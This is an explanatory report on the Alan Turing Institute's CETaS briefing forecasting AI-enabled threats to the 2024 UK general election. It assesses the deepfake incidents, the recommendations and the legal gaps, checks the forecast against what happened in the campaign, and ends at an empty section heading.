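# The CETaS forecast of AI threats to the 2024 UK general election

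## What was the CETaS briefing, and what evidence did it rest on?

*AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election* is a briefing paper about how people might use artificial intelligence to interfere with the British general election of 4 July 2024. It was published by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre within the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The paper came out on 29 May 2024, a week after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the election and five weeks before the vote. CETaS thought AI was unlikely to decide who won. It was more worried that AI would mislead some voters, fuel abuse of candidates and erode trust in the election.

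Sam Stockwell, a research associate at CETaS who studies national security and the online world, was the paper's lead author. His co-authors were Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop. Hughes had worked on disinformation at the research organisation RAND Europe before joining CETaS, and Swatton was a data scientist in the institute's defence and security research team, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*, the notice for a public discussion of the findings. According to That Tech Dive's *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024), a blog post by a reader of the paper, the team began work well before Sunak announced the election, with the many elections taking place worldwide in 2024 in mind.

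At the time of the May briefing, CETaS planned one follow-up, for September, according to the technology news site TechInformed. It eventually wrote two. Stockwell cites both in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. The first, from September 2024, analysed the UK and European elections, and the second, from November 2024, covered safeguarding future elections. The May briefing is therefore the first of three CETaS reports on the 2024 elections, and the only one published before the British vote.

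The influence operations in the briefing's title are organised attempts to change what a population believes or does, often by deceptive means. Governments and political groups ran them long before generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a prompt. According to Simon and Altay (2025) in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, the term "generative AI" became prominent after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Britain had last held a general election in 2019, so the 2024 election would be its first with such tools in wide public use.

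A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI that shows someone saying or doing something they did not. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone knowingly spreads. Misinformation is false or misleading content regardless of intent, so a clip can start as disinformation and later spread as misinformation.

### The fears of the time

Many people were already warning about AI's effect on elections. Simon and Altay collected some of the early predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and cited a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. In *The AI election that wasn't*, Margetts recalls that commentators labelled the British vote, like most others that year, "the AI election".

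Britain also had two scares of its own, both involving audio. On 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party conference opened in Liverpool, a pseudonymous X account with around 3,600 followers posted what it described as a recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, swearing at a member of his staff. The clip had more than 1.5 million views within three days, according to *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing at his staff is genuine* (2023), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Two Conservative MPs, including the security minister Tom Tugendhat, publicly called it a fake. Labour later complained that X had refused to take down faked audio of Starmer, TechInformed reported. A companion clip, in which a similar-sounding speaker says he hates Liverpool, was still circulating two years later, and one post on X drew more than 270,000 views on the eve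 of Labour's 2025 conference, according to Full Fact's *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025).

There is good reason to disbelieve the swearing clip that people usually call a deepfake, but the evidence doesn't prove that AI produced it. Full Fact found nothing to suggest that the recording was genuine, and could not establish whether its maker had used AI, ordinary editing or an impersonator. One experienced audio professional found no AI glitches in it, and some of his tests pointed towards a real recording, but he also found that he could clone Starmer's voice very convincingly. The detection company Reality Defender put the probability of manipulation at 75%, and a British government analysis reportedly confirmed that the clip was fake, according to The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*.

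The other clip did more visible harm. On 9 November 2023 a TikTok account called HJB News shared audio of a voice like that of Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London. The voice disparaged Remembrance weekend, when Britain commemorates its war dead, insisted that a pro-Palestinian march planned for Saturday 11 November should take precedence, and said "I control the Met Police." The BBC article *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder* traced the recording to that account, whose owner denied making it. The clip spread quickly, including among far-right groups, and prompted a surge of hateful comments about Khan. Counter-protesters clashed with police that Saturday, and Khan later said "we almost had serious disorder".

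It is hard to know how much the fake contributed to the trouble. Sunak had already called the march disrespectful and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, had wanted it cancelled, so an angry crowd had reasons to gather without the recording. The hateful messages are easier to connect to the clip. The clip also exposed a gap in the law, since the Metropolitan Police examined it and concluded that it was not a criminal offence. The case also shows why it is useful to distinguish disinformation from misinformation. Whoever scripted the words knew they were false, while the man behind one of the larger accounts that shared them apologised and told the BBC that he had made "a big mistake".

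Neither clip appeared during a general election campaign, and nobody showed that either had changed any votes. But they made it easy to imagine a similar recording in the last days before a poll, when there would be little time to rebut it. This had just happened in Slovakia, where faked audio in which an opposition leader and a journalist seemed to plot to buy votes appeared two days before polling opened on 30 September 2023. According to The Record, Slovak law bars the media and politicians from making campaign announcements in those two days, which made a public rebuttal difficult.

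The best-known measure of public anxiety is a poll by YouGov (2024), which asked 4,726 adults in Great Britain how much impact deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have on the general election. The two highest answers drew 14% and 35%, which make up the 49% that McLoughlin, in *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, describes as expecting a fair or great deal of impact. YouGov ran the poll on 31 May, two days after CETaS published its briefing, so the poll is a good record of the public mood at the time but cannot have been part of the briefing's evidence. It also measures what people expected, and they could expect deepfakes to have a large effect without ever having seen one.

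*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024), by another team at the Turing Institute, surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June. The team showed respondents descriptions of six deepfakes that had really circulated, including the Khan and Starmer audio, mixed with five that the researchers had invented to check for false memories. Only 5.7% recalled the real ones, while more than nine in ten were concerned that deepfakes could manipulate public opinion. More people, 34%, said they had seen a political deepfake of any kind, but that question was not limited to British fakes or to ones meant to deceive.

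### Nineteen elections out of 112

CETaS tried to establish how AI had affected elections so far. That Tech Dive describes the method as a combination of case studies, existing literature and advice from experts in AI, cybersecurity and political science. The most widely repeated figure came from the review of elections. On the day of publication, Horton (2024) reported in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* that of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, "just 19" had examples of AI-enabled interference.

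Nineteen out of 112 is 17%, or about one election in six. But the 112 includes elections that were still to come, and most of those had had little chance to show any interference by late May. Some reports left this out; TechInformed described all 112 as elections "since January 2023", as though all of them were over.

The share of completed elections with a case depends on how many of the 112 elections had already taken place. Hypothetical figures show how much it could vary. Assuming all 19 cases came from completed elections, the share would be 32% if 60 elections had taken place, 26% if 72 had, and 21% if 90 had.

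A few of the 19 elections may not have happened yet, because fakes can circulate long before a vote, as the Starmer clip did. If three were still to come, the 26% would fall to 16 ÷ 72, or 22%, which is still above the headline 17%. The rate among past elections was above 17% as long as the rate among upcoming ones was below it. The upcoming rate seems very likely to have been below 17%, because many of those campaigns had hardly started.

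So the phrase "just 19" made interference look rarer than it had been. The starting date may have had the same effect. The count began in January 2023, barely a month after ChatGPT appeared, so people had little time to learn the new tools before the earliest elections it covered.

An election could enter the tally only if somebody had noticed AI-made material and reported it. McLoughlin, writing about the British campaign, pointed out that false content may spread through private groups that researchers struggle to enter, and the same must be true of many of the 112. The tally can also be too high. Counting the Starmer swearing clip as AI interference, for example, would require a judgement that Full Fact, with expert help, declined to make. A country where one crude fake surfaced also counts the same as a country with a sustained campaign. The 19 are elections with at least one known example,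 and from that count we can infer little about how much AI-made material voters saw and nothing about whether it changed their minds.

To look for effects on the outcome, the researchers compared election results with how opinion polls had suggested candidates would perform. They reasoned that a fake that changed the outcome of a race should leave a visible gap between the polls and the results. Government Technology's *Is the Impact of AI on the Election Being Overblown?*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review essay, quotes the briefing as finding no "clear signs of significant changes in election results" compared with that expected performance. This method is much better at detecting a large upset than a small shift.

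### The central judgement

Stockwell and Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, restated the conclusion in *Ticking Time Bomb* (2024), a June article for a security magazine. They wrote that there was limited evidence to date that AI had prevented a candidate from winning compared with the expected result. But they also saw early signs of damage to the broader democratic system. Voters were confused over whether content was real, which harmed the standing of online sources in general. Deepfakes were stirring up hatred of political figures, which threatened their safety. Politicians were exploiting AI disinformation for possible electoral gain.

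The statement about results concerns the past, but press reports sometimes turned it into a prediction. The Independent's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says* reported that the researchers had found limited evidence that AI "will" directly affect results. Using the record since January 2023 to predict what would happen in July 2024 requires assuming that the tools would not become much more persuasive in five weeks, and that nobody was holding back something worse for Britain. Both assumptions were reasonable over so short a period, but would be much less safe over several years.

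The warning about wider damage rested on individual cases, with no count comparable to that of the 19 elections. The Khan audio is a fair example of a fake that stirred up hatred. The Starmer clip fits the worry about confusion, because specialists who examined it could not agree on what it was. The support for the claim about politicians is harder to judge, and accounts of it differ. Stockwell and Babuta listed it among the damage already visible, whereas TechInformed reported only that politicians "could" exploit AI disinformation.

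Cases like these can show that a harm exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, especially when they are famous. According to TechInformed's summary of the briefing, examples of AI misuse were scarce, but mainstream media often amplified them, which inflated public anxiety about the threat. If that is right, some of the lost trust came from coverage of deepfakes rather than the deepfakes themselves, and a national institute warning about them in the middle of a campaign ran some risk of adding to it. Babuta seems to have seen this danger. "We shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure," he said in the statement that accompanied the paper, but he also urged regulators to act at once.

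## What threats did it expect, and what did it want done?

CETaS sorted the threats into three categories, which TechInformed described in its report on the briefing.

Campaign threats are attempts to change how people vote, or what they think of a candidate or a political issue. For example, someone could clone a candidate's voice from recorded speeches, use it to fake an insult and post the clip from an anonymous account. Voters who believed the clip might stay at home or switch to a rival.

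Information threats damage the information voters rely on, or their confidence in the outcome. For example, a fake local news story about a polling station moving might lead some people to go to the wrong building and give up. The story can do harm without favouring any candidate, and people who fell for it may distrust accurate notices afterwards.

Infrastructure threats are attacks on the people and systems that run elections. One tactic is phishing, where an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get an election official's password. AI lets an attacker with poor English write a fluent email and adapt it to each recipient. Another tactic is hack and leak, where an attacker steals private material and publishes it, sometimes altered, to damage a target. The attacker could add one AI-written message to a thousand genuine ones, and the victim could hardly dispute it without confirming that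 the rest were real.

The categories overlap. For example, a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn hurts the candidate and misinforms voters about whom they can vote for.

### The timeline

The briefing also set out when each threat would emerge and how long the authorities would have to respond. CETaS based this timeline on recent elections and academic literature, according to TechInformed. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* gives the fullest account of the timeline.

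The briefing warned that people could use AI in the months, weeks and hours before the vote to smear candidates, falsely claim that a candidate had withdrawn, shift opinion on an issue or make deceptive political adverts. They could also use a chatbot such as ChatGPT to write fake campaign endorsements.

CETaS thought deepfakes, false information about voting and AI-made "knowledge sources", such as fake news articles, were likely to circulate during polling. These would confuse voters about how, where and when to vote. It thought the most likely threats after polling were premature declarations that a candidate had won, and deepfakes and bots (automated accounts) alleging fraud.

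### How much of this could turn out wrong?

UKAuthority, TechInformed, and Stockwell and Babuta's own article give no probability for any of these threats, and none says how far a fake would have to spread to count. The wording is therefore the only guide to how confident CETaS was.

A forecast that somebody "could" fake a withdrawal can't be scored, because it would be true even if nobody had done so before 4 July. "Likely" is better, because it should mean a chance above one half. "Most likely" might mean that fraud claims would probably appear, or only that they were more probable than other threats after the vote, which can be true even if their chance was 5%.

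The table lists each threat as a checkable statement about the 2024 election. In every case the content must be AI-made, and a fact-checker, news organisation or research group must have documented it.

| Threat | Reported wording | Checkable version | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smears of candidates | Could | A new deepfake discredits a candidate before polling day | Yes, but similar fakes had already appeared |
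| False withdrawals | Could | A fake announces that a named candidate has withdrawn | Yes |
| Shifting views on an issue | Could | None without a narrower definition | No, almost any political post would count |
| Deceptive adverts | Could | A paid political advert contains a fabricated scene or quotation | Yes |
| Fake endorsements | Could | A campaigner publishes an endorsement that the supposed endorser never gave | Yes |
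| Deepfakes during polling | Likely | A new deepfake of a candidate circulates on 4 July | Yes |
| False voting information | Likely | A post gives a wrong time, place or method of voting | Yes |
| Fake news sources | Likely | A fake article or news site misleads readers about voting | Yes |
| Premature victory claims | Most likely | A post declares a winner before the official result | Yes, if honest projections from the exit poll don't count |
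| Fraud claims | Most likely | Deepfakes or bots allege fraud after polls close | Barely, since a handful of bots would be enough |

The three "likely" threats test the forecast better together than separately. If each had a 60% chance of appearing and they were independent, the chance of seeing none of them would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so their absence by polling day would be strong evidence against the forecast. But they probably weren't independent. A group with the skill and motive to make a fake video could also make a fake news article, and if no such group was interested in Britain, none of the three might appear. If they always occurred together, the chance of seeing none would be 40%, and their absence would be much weaker evidence.

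Judging the forecast only on whether such content did "circulate" would give it too much credit, because one obscure post with the wrong polling hours would be enough. CETaS also expected the content to cause confusion, and checking that requires evidence about what voters believed.

CETaS had the clearest precedents for smears before a vote, in the Starmer and Khan clips and in Slovakia, yet the summaries say only that such smears "could" happen, while calling other threats "likely" or "most likely". The difference may come from how people summarised the paper. The "could" appears in UKAuthority's account, and the stronger wording comes from Stockwell and Babuta's own article, which leaves out the part of the timeline before the vote.

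Infrastructure threats are the hardest to check, and UKAuthority's account of the timeline leaves them out. An official who deletes a phishing email leaves no public record of it, and even a careful investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, warned in October 2026 of persistent hacking and phishing attacks against the regulator (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). His warning confirms that attackers are interested, but not that they use AI.

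### The recommendations

CETaS addressed much of its advice to the Electoral Commission and to Ofcom, the communications regulator. UKAuthority reports that CETaS wanted them to write guidelines on how parties should use AI in campaigning, and to ask the parties for voluntary agreements. It also wanted clear labels on AI-generated election material.

These measures suit some of the threats much better than others. Signing an agreement would give a party a reason not to invent endorsements, but anonymous or pseudonymous accounts, like those that posted the Starmer and Khan clips, wouldn't sign one.

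An earlier open letter had also asked parties to agree guidelines on AI in campaigns. Darren Hughes (2024), who co-signed it as head of the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, described it in *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference* on 9 May, almost three weeks before CETaS published. On 29 May Stockwell was still complaining that there was "no clear guidance", although The Independent reported that some social media platforms had already begun labelling AI-generated material.

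CETaS also wanted the two regulators to work with the Independent Press Standards Organisation, a press regulator, on guidance for journalists covering content that was or might be AI-generated. It was especially concerned about polling day, when British broadcasters must stop discussing election issues while people vote. A fake that appeared that morning could spread online for hours while television and radio were limited in what they could say about it, much as in Slovakia.

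CETaS asked the Electoral Commission to include warnings about AI in its voter information, for example about attempts to mislead people over when and where to vote.

CETaS addressed its remaining proposals to the government's Defending Democracy Taskforce and its Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit. It wanted them to run exercises simulating deepfakes of candidates and attempts to suppress votes, with local election officials, the media and social media companies taking part. It also asked the taskforce to keep a live repository of AI-generated material from recent and upcoming elections, so analysts could spot trends and plan public information campaigns.

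It is unclear how much of this happened before 4 July. Officials can hold exercises or collect fakes without announcing it, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that they did nothing. The government has *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials*, which describes fake text, images, video and audio. It covers much of what CETaS wanted people to know, but it is written for candidates and officials, while CETaS wanted to reach ordinary voters.

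The government later planned to consult on a code of conduct to give the public more confidence that campaigns were honest, according to a Full Fact briefing written before the government introduced its elections bill. The code may be a successor to the proposed voluntary agreements.

### The gaps in the law

CETaS said that electoral law on AI was ambiguous and that this could encourage misuse. By contrast, a minister had told the House of Lords three weeks earlier, on 8 May 2024, that existing offences already addressed deepfakes meant to influence elections (debate record republished by Parallel Parliament, 2024). The minister's examples were foreign interference, false communications and the offences in the Representation of the People Act.

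Each of these offences covers only some deepfakes. The foreign interference offence requires a link to a foreign power, so it doesn't apply to a British hoaxer acting alone. The false communications offence requires the sender to intend psychological or physical harm to the likely audience, so it may not cover someone who only wants to change votes.

Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 is more relevant. It bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct made to affect the election result. It is debatable whether a faked recording of a candidate counts, because it attributes words to them without directly stating anything about them. Section 106 also bans false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, but only if they are made to get another candidate elected. Fake endorsements may fall outside it entirely, because they misrepresent the endorser's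 views.

The Electoral Commission has also pointed to a gap here. Full Fact cites the Commission's concern in *Protecting our democracy from the harms of misinformation and disinformation* and asks Parliament to make the offence expressly include deepfakes. It also wants campaigners to label any deepfake with the person and party behind it, which is similar to what CETaS proposed in May 2024. In November 2024, CETaS asked the government to review defamation, privacy and electoral laws and to look for gaps in the powers of Ofcom and the Commission, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*.

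A later case suggests that the minister was too confident. In October 2025 a fake video claimed that the Conservative MP George Freeman was defecting to Reform UK. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. Freeman could in principle sue for defamation, but that is expensive, and he would first have to find out whom to sue.

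### The detection pilot

In April 2026 the Electoral Commission began piloting software to look for political deepfakes. The pilot deals with some of the same threats as the CETaS forecast, and the Commission's announcement gives the examples of false videos saying that a candidate has withdrawn and fake audio of a candidate making offensive remarks. UKAuthority lists no such system among CETaS's 2024 recommendations, so the pilot doesn't simply implement its advice.

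The software gives each suspect item a confidence score, and a human analyst reviews every potential deepfake before the Commission acts, Rangarajan told Eichler (2026) in *Fighting the Fakes*. The review matters because calling a genuine recording fake would mislead voters. The Commission can then refer material to the police and other bodies, correct false claims about voting, or ask a platform to remove the content. It can't order a removal. It wanted the government to give it that power, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory's (2026) January summary of a Guardian report.

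The pilot ran from April to June and covered the 7 May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. It monitored audio and video, so it did not cover several threats on the CETaS list, including fake news articles, text posts with false voting information and phishing emails. But the Commission said it would collate the evidence it found, which could provide part of the repository that CETaS wanted.

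The Commission promised to share its findings after the May elections, but no evaluation seems to have appeared by early December, so it is hard to say whether the system works. When Eichler asked how the Commission would evaluate the pilot, Rangarajan talked about acting quickly on false information but gave no numerical target. An evaluation would need to include false alarms and an estimate of how many deepfakes the software missed, because it could catch an impressive number and still miss most of them.

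Ball reported that by October 2026 the Commission was nevertheless developing a system to alert candidates within three hours when a significant deepfake appears on social media. That would be quick enough for most of a campaign. On polling day, though, voting ends at 10pm, so an alert about a clip posted after 7pm could arrive after the polls had closed.

### The Representation of the People Bill

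Parliament is now considering the Representation of the People Bill, the main opportunity to change the law. The bill would lower the voting age to 16 and change the rules on political finance, among much else. When the government introduced it, Full Fact (2026) said it "does little" about misinformation and disinformation.

The Bill's nearest equivalent to a label on AI material is a wider duty to use imprints, which are notices showing who is behind campaign material. Campaigners outside the parties who spend below a certain threshold don't currently have to put imprints on unpaid online posts, according to the government's policy paper *Imprints* (2026), and the Bill would tighten this rule. An imprint shows voters who promoted a video, but not whether the events in it happened. People who post fakes anonymously are also unlikely to add one.

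Some politicians want the Bill to deal with deepfakes directly. Before it was introduced, around six MPs from different parties, including Freeman and Labour's Emily Darlington, were discussing possible amendments with a few peers, according to PoliticsHome. In March 2026 the minister Samantha Dixon received a written question about updating the false-statement offence in section 106 to help tackle misleading deepfakes. She replied that the government recognised the threat deepfakes posed to elections, according to Parallel Parliament's *Election Offences* (2026).

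On 30 November 2026 several peers asked for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online, Mortimer reported. This is a real difficulty, since experts who examined the Starmer clip couldn't establish how its maker had produced it, and a criminal court would need much better evidence than a confidence score.

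But the objection applies mainly to a law that requires proof that AI was used. Parliament could instead ban knowingly false depictions of candidates, however people make them, which is roughly what Full Fact wants from a clearer false-statement offence. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the events never happened and that the publisher knew it. That can also be difficult, but a candidate's diary, witnesses or an original recording may show that the events never happened even when software can't.

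The Bill is not yet law. The Lords version dates from 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), and peers were still examining it in committee at the end of November. *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026), an article for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, reported that the government had tabled almost 300 amendments by then. Rangarajan told MPs that week that several of the Bill's political finance measures should be stronger.

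## Which of the expected threats appeared in the 2024 campaign?

In September 2024, CETaS reported 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. A viral case is misleading AI-made content that spread widely. Carter doesn't give a minimum number of views or explain how CETaS confirmed that AI was involved, and neither does Full Fact, which cited the 16 cases in evidence to Parliament in 2026.

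Stockwell told Parliament in January 2025 that CETaS had monitored "open-source literature" about AI in the election, and most of the incidents he described came from news reports. So, like the earlier tally of 19 elections, this count would miss fakes that nobody reported, probably including most of those in private chats. The BBC's Marianna Spring, who followed the campaign through the social media accounts of 24 fictional voters, couldn't see private group chats either (*This wasn't the social media election everyone expected*).

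The total could also be too high, because some of the best-known "AI" fakes may have been human impressions. The cases weren't all separate efforts either, since one group of X users promoted at least four of the campaign's fake clips. If CETaS counted all four, a quarter of its cases involved that group.

A British team relying on published reports would find fakes in English more easily than fakes in Polish or Hungarian, so the comparison with Europe doesn't show that Britain was the bigger target.

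The table compares the May forecast with what CETaS, Full Fact, the BBC, election observers and academics recorded. "Weaker form" means something similar happened but lacked an important feature of the threat CETaS described. "Not reported" means none of these accounts describes a British case.

| Expected threat | What happened in the campaign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smears of candidates | Fake clips of Wes Streeting and Luke Akehurst | Seen |
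| False withdrawals | No known case | Not reported |
| Shifting views on an issue | Facebook pages and fake news sites attacked support for Ukraine | Seen, but the forecast was too vague to fail |
| Deceptive political adverts | Investment scams used fake videos of Sunak and Starmer | Weaker form |
| Fake endorsements | No known case | Not reported |
| Deepfakes during polling | Fake audio of Streeting went viral just before polls opened | Weaker form |
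| False voting information | No known case | Not reported |
| Fake news sources | CopyCop published AI-rewritten articles, but not to confuse people about voting | Weaker form |
| Premature victory claims | No known case | Not reported |
| Fraud claims by deepfakes or bots | No known case | Not reported |
| AI-enabled attacks on election systems | No known case | Not reported |

### Smears

On 3 June the BBC programme Politics Live discussed a social media post by the Labour politician Diane Abbott. A clip soon appeared on X in which Wes Streeting, then Labour's shadow health secretary, seemed to mutter "silly woman". Full Fact's *Clip supposedly showing Wes Streeting call Diane Abbott a ‘silly woman’* (2024), published the next day, compared the clip with the original broadcast, which contained no such remark.

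The people behind the clip had tried to make it harder to check. The BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* reports that an account called Men for Wes posted it and other accounts vouched for it in the comments. One user, "Murray", claimed to be a floor manager on the programme. Another falsely suggested that the BBC had removed the episode from its streaming service. When the same network shared a video that appeared to show the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst calling voters "thick", Murray claimed to be a sound engineer.

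The network's videos drew tens of thousands of views. Volunteer fact-checkers on X labelled the Streeting and Akehurst clips as fakes within hours, and X later suspended Men for Wes and removed some of the other accounts, the BBC reported. But hours before polls opened on 4 July, the network's members promoted an audio clip in which a voice like Streeting's swore at a member of the public who disagreed with him about Gaza. The clip got more than a million views, and Streeting said another politician had contacted him believing it was real.

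This clip came closest to the polling-day deepfake that CETaS had thought likely, though it appeared a few hours early. The figure of a million views comes from an article published on 8 July, after the election, so it's unclear how many people heard the clip before they voted.

Southern, in *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, thought the Streeting recording was a poor impression of him rather than a deepfake. She thought the "silly woman" clip was another impression, spliced into the real footage. In the Akehurst video, someone had used AI to move his mouth, but the voice again sounded to her like a person doing an impression. Full Fact was more cautious and listed a clip of Streeting swearing about Gaza among apparently synthetic content that no one could verify.

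CETaS correctly predicted that someone would fabricate a candidate's words. But if Southern is right, the most widely heard new fake of the campaign required only a microphone and help from friends, so AI added little to the attack.

Southern also argued that the BBC had wrongly grouped jokes with serious deception. "Shitposting", the network's own word for its activity, means posting ironic, low-effort material to get a reaction. Her argument is fair for some of the clips, such as one that made Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, seem to make an obscene joke about a milkshake. It is less convincing for the Streeting video. Men for Wes told the BBC that it wanted to "muddy the water". A 64-year-old man planning to switch from the Conservatives to Labour said he had at first thought the "silly woman" video could be real. Insiders may have seen the fake witnesses in the comments as part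 of the joke, but he had no way to know that.

Older fakes also returned. Full Fact reported that one post of the clip in which Starmer supposedly says he hates Liverpool had more than 400,000 views by 1 July. The clip dates from 2023, so it doesn't count as a new smear.

Three days before the vote, Channel 4 News reported that a pornographic website was hosting fake images of British politicians. Channel 4 News found more than 400 images of over 30 politicians, according to Firstpost. The politicians included Labour's deputy leader, Angela Rayner, and the Conservative cabinet ministers Gillian Keegan and Penny Mordaunt. The Labour politician Stella Creasy said she felt "sick" when she learned about the images, and some of the women contacted the police, according to The Guardian's *British female politicians targeted by fake pornography* (2024).

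Many of these images had been online for years, and some were crude Photoshop edits rather than deepfakes. They are strong evidence that women in politics faced this kind of abuse, but much weaker evidence that anyone made them to affect the 2024 election. Horton's summary of the May forecast mentions attacks on candidates' reputations and deepfakes that incite hatred, but not pornography.

### Adverts

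Fake videos of both main party leaders appeared in paid adverts, but the people who made them wanted money. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) examined one in which Starmer appeared to promote a plan to pull people "out of the crisis". Scammers had used AI to alter footage of a speech about energy that he gave in Scotland. The video was part of a campaign that ran on Facebook and Instagram from 2022 to early 2024 and promised high returns on investments.

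In January 2024, before Sunak called the election, the communications company Fenimore Harper found more than 100 scam video adverts impersonating him, which had reached as many as 400,000 people in a month, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024). McLoughlin also found deepfakes of Sunak and Starmer in Facebook's advert library when he studied the campaign, and described them as poorly produced financial scams.

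None of these examples closely matches the deceptive *political* adverts that CETaS had warned of. A viewer might have thought less of Sunak after seeing him appear to promote a dubious investment, but the advert contained no appeal for votes. McLoughlin found that the parties mostly avoided using AI to create images of their candidates or opponents directly. Some campaigners generated a background with AI and added real faces with ordinary editing software.

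The parties could mislead people without AI. Days before the vote, the Conservatives ran adverts claiming that Labour would introduce a "national ULEZ" that July, extending a charge like London's on more polluting vehicles to roads across the country. Labour denied having such a plan, and Full Fact found no specific evidence of one. The Conservatives may have posted more than 800 versions of the advert, according to Facebook's ad library.

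### Fake news sites and foreign pages

CopyCop was a network of fake news websites that used chatbots to rewrite real articles with a political slant. The security company Recorded Future judged that the network's operators were probably in Russia. By March 2024 they had uploaded more than 19,000 articles, and many of the sites seemed to publish automatically every hour, according to its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024).

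The sites aimed at British readers included Great British Geopolitics and the London Crier. Their articles attacked Sunak's government as authoritarian and argued against supporting Ukraine. The operators carelessly left the chatbot instruction in more than 90 articles on Great British Geopolitics, revealing that a machine had rewritten them. Although the site was supposedly British, the instruction was to take a conservative stance against the policies of Emmanuel Macron, the French president.

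One British-themed story did spread widely. On 1 April the London Crier claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought Highgrove House, a home of King Charles, for £20 million. One post about it got over 250,000 views in a day. Recorded Future discusses the story alongside the small share of CopyCop articles that people wrote, so it's poor evidence that AI-written news spreads widely. The story also appeared seven weeks before Sunak called the election.

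By the time the campaign began, CopyCop's operators were more interested in America. They registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May, mostly about the US elections, and by early June their new AI-generated content had attracted little or no attention on social media, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). CETaS similarly reported in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) that many of the articles aimed at Britain drew little engagement, although Russian influencers passed some on to tens of thousands of users.

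CopyCop was trying to weaken support for military aid to Ukraine, not to confuse people about voting, so it better fits the forecast's much vaguer warning about shifting views on an issue. The operation also wasn't new, since Recorded Future had published its first report about it on 9 May, almost three weeks before the CETaS forecast.

The New World's *The anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters*, written with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, identified six Facebook pages that pushed a similar message and had more than 200,000 followers between them. Four promoted far-right views and two promoted far-left views, but all six criticised Ukraine. Each had at least one administrator in Nigeria. Facebook said that most of their followers were outside the UK, mainly in Vietnam, which suggests that somebody had inflated the numbers. However, a researcher found that the majority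 of the 600 accounts that engaged most with the pages gave a British location.

Stockwell told Parliament that networks linked to the Russian government had used xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages to spread pro-Kremlin positions. The evidence for the Russian link looks weaker than this claim suggests. Researchers told the Bureau that the pages used tactics typical of Russian operations, but one said that others might use the same tactics. Facebook removed the pages because their owners posed as British, and its statement didn't name Russia. The Bureau's article doesn't mention AI images, and the pages' basic deception, pretending to be British, didn't depend on them.

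Dawn reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, called the pages a classic example of Russian methods but also "relatively typical, low-level stuff". ODIHR (2025), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, wrote in the summary of its final report that no significant cases of disinformation or foreign interference had come to light by election day. ODIHR sent only five experts, so it was mainly judging what others had reported.

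### What nobody reported

The lack of reports about the remaining threats is stronger evidence of their absence in some cases than in others. A candidate falsely declared to have withdrawn would have good reason to complain in public, and so would a celebrity whose endorsement a campaigner had invented. It therefore seems unlikely that either kind of fake spread far.

False voting information is harder to rule out. Full Fact spent more than 450 hours monitoring the campaign and issued about 217 verdicts on claims, so it would probably have noticed a popular post with the wrong polling date, but it could easily have missed a message about one polling station in a neighbourhood WhatsApp group. CETaS had called this threat likely. The lack of any documented case is evidence against that forecast, though it is not conclusive.

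The silence means least for attacks on election systems, which may never become public.

The result also limited the opportunity for the threats CETaS expected after polling. Labour won by a landslide, and British broadcasters publish an exit poll as soon as voting ends, with official results following through the night. Anyone who falsely declared a winner would have had only a few hours to do it. According to ODIHR, nobody brought a legal petition to contest the results. The best-known rumour about election integrity after the vote was that the Reform UK candidate Mark Matlock, a real person, was AI-generated.

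In January 2025 Stockwell still listed voter suppression and deepfakes alleging fraud as future risks. He described fake recordings of candidates or officials telling voters their polling station had closed, and fake videos of people stuffing ballot boxes. He thought the fraud claims would be especially dangerous in a close race. Britain's 2024 race wasn't close, so it was a weak test of that warning. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) reports attempts to use AI to reduce turnout in elections elsewhere in 2025.

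### Pranksters, bots and ordinary editing

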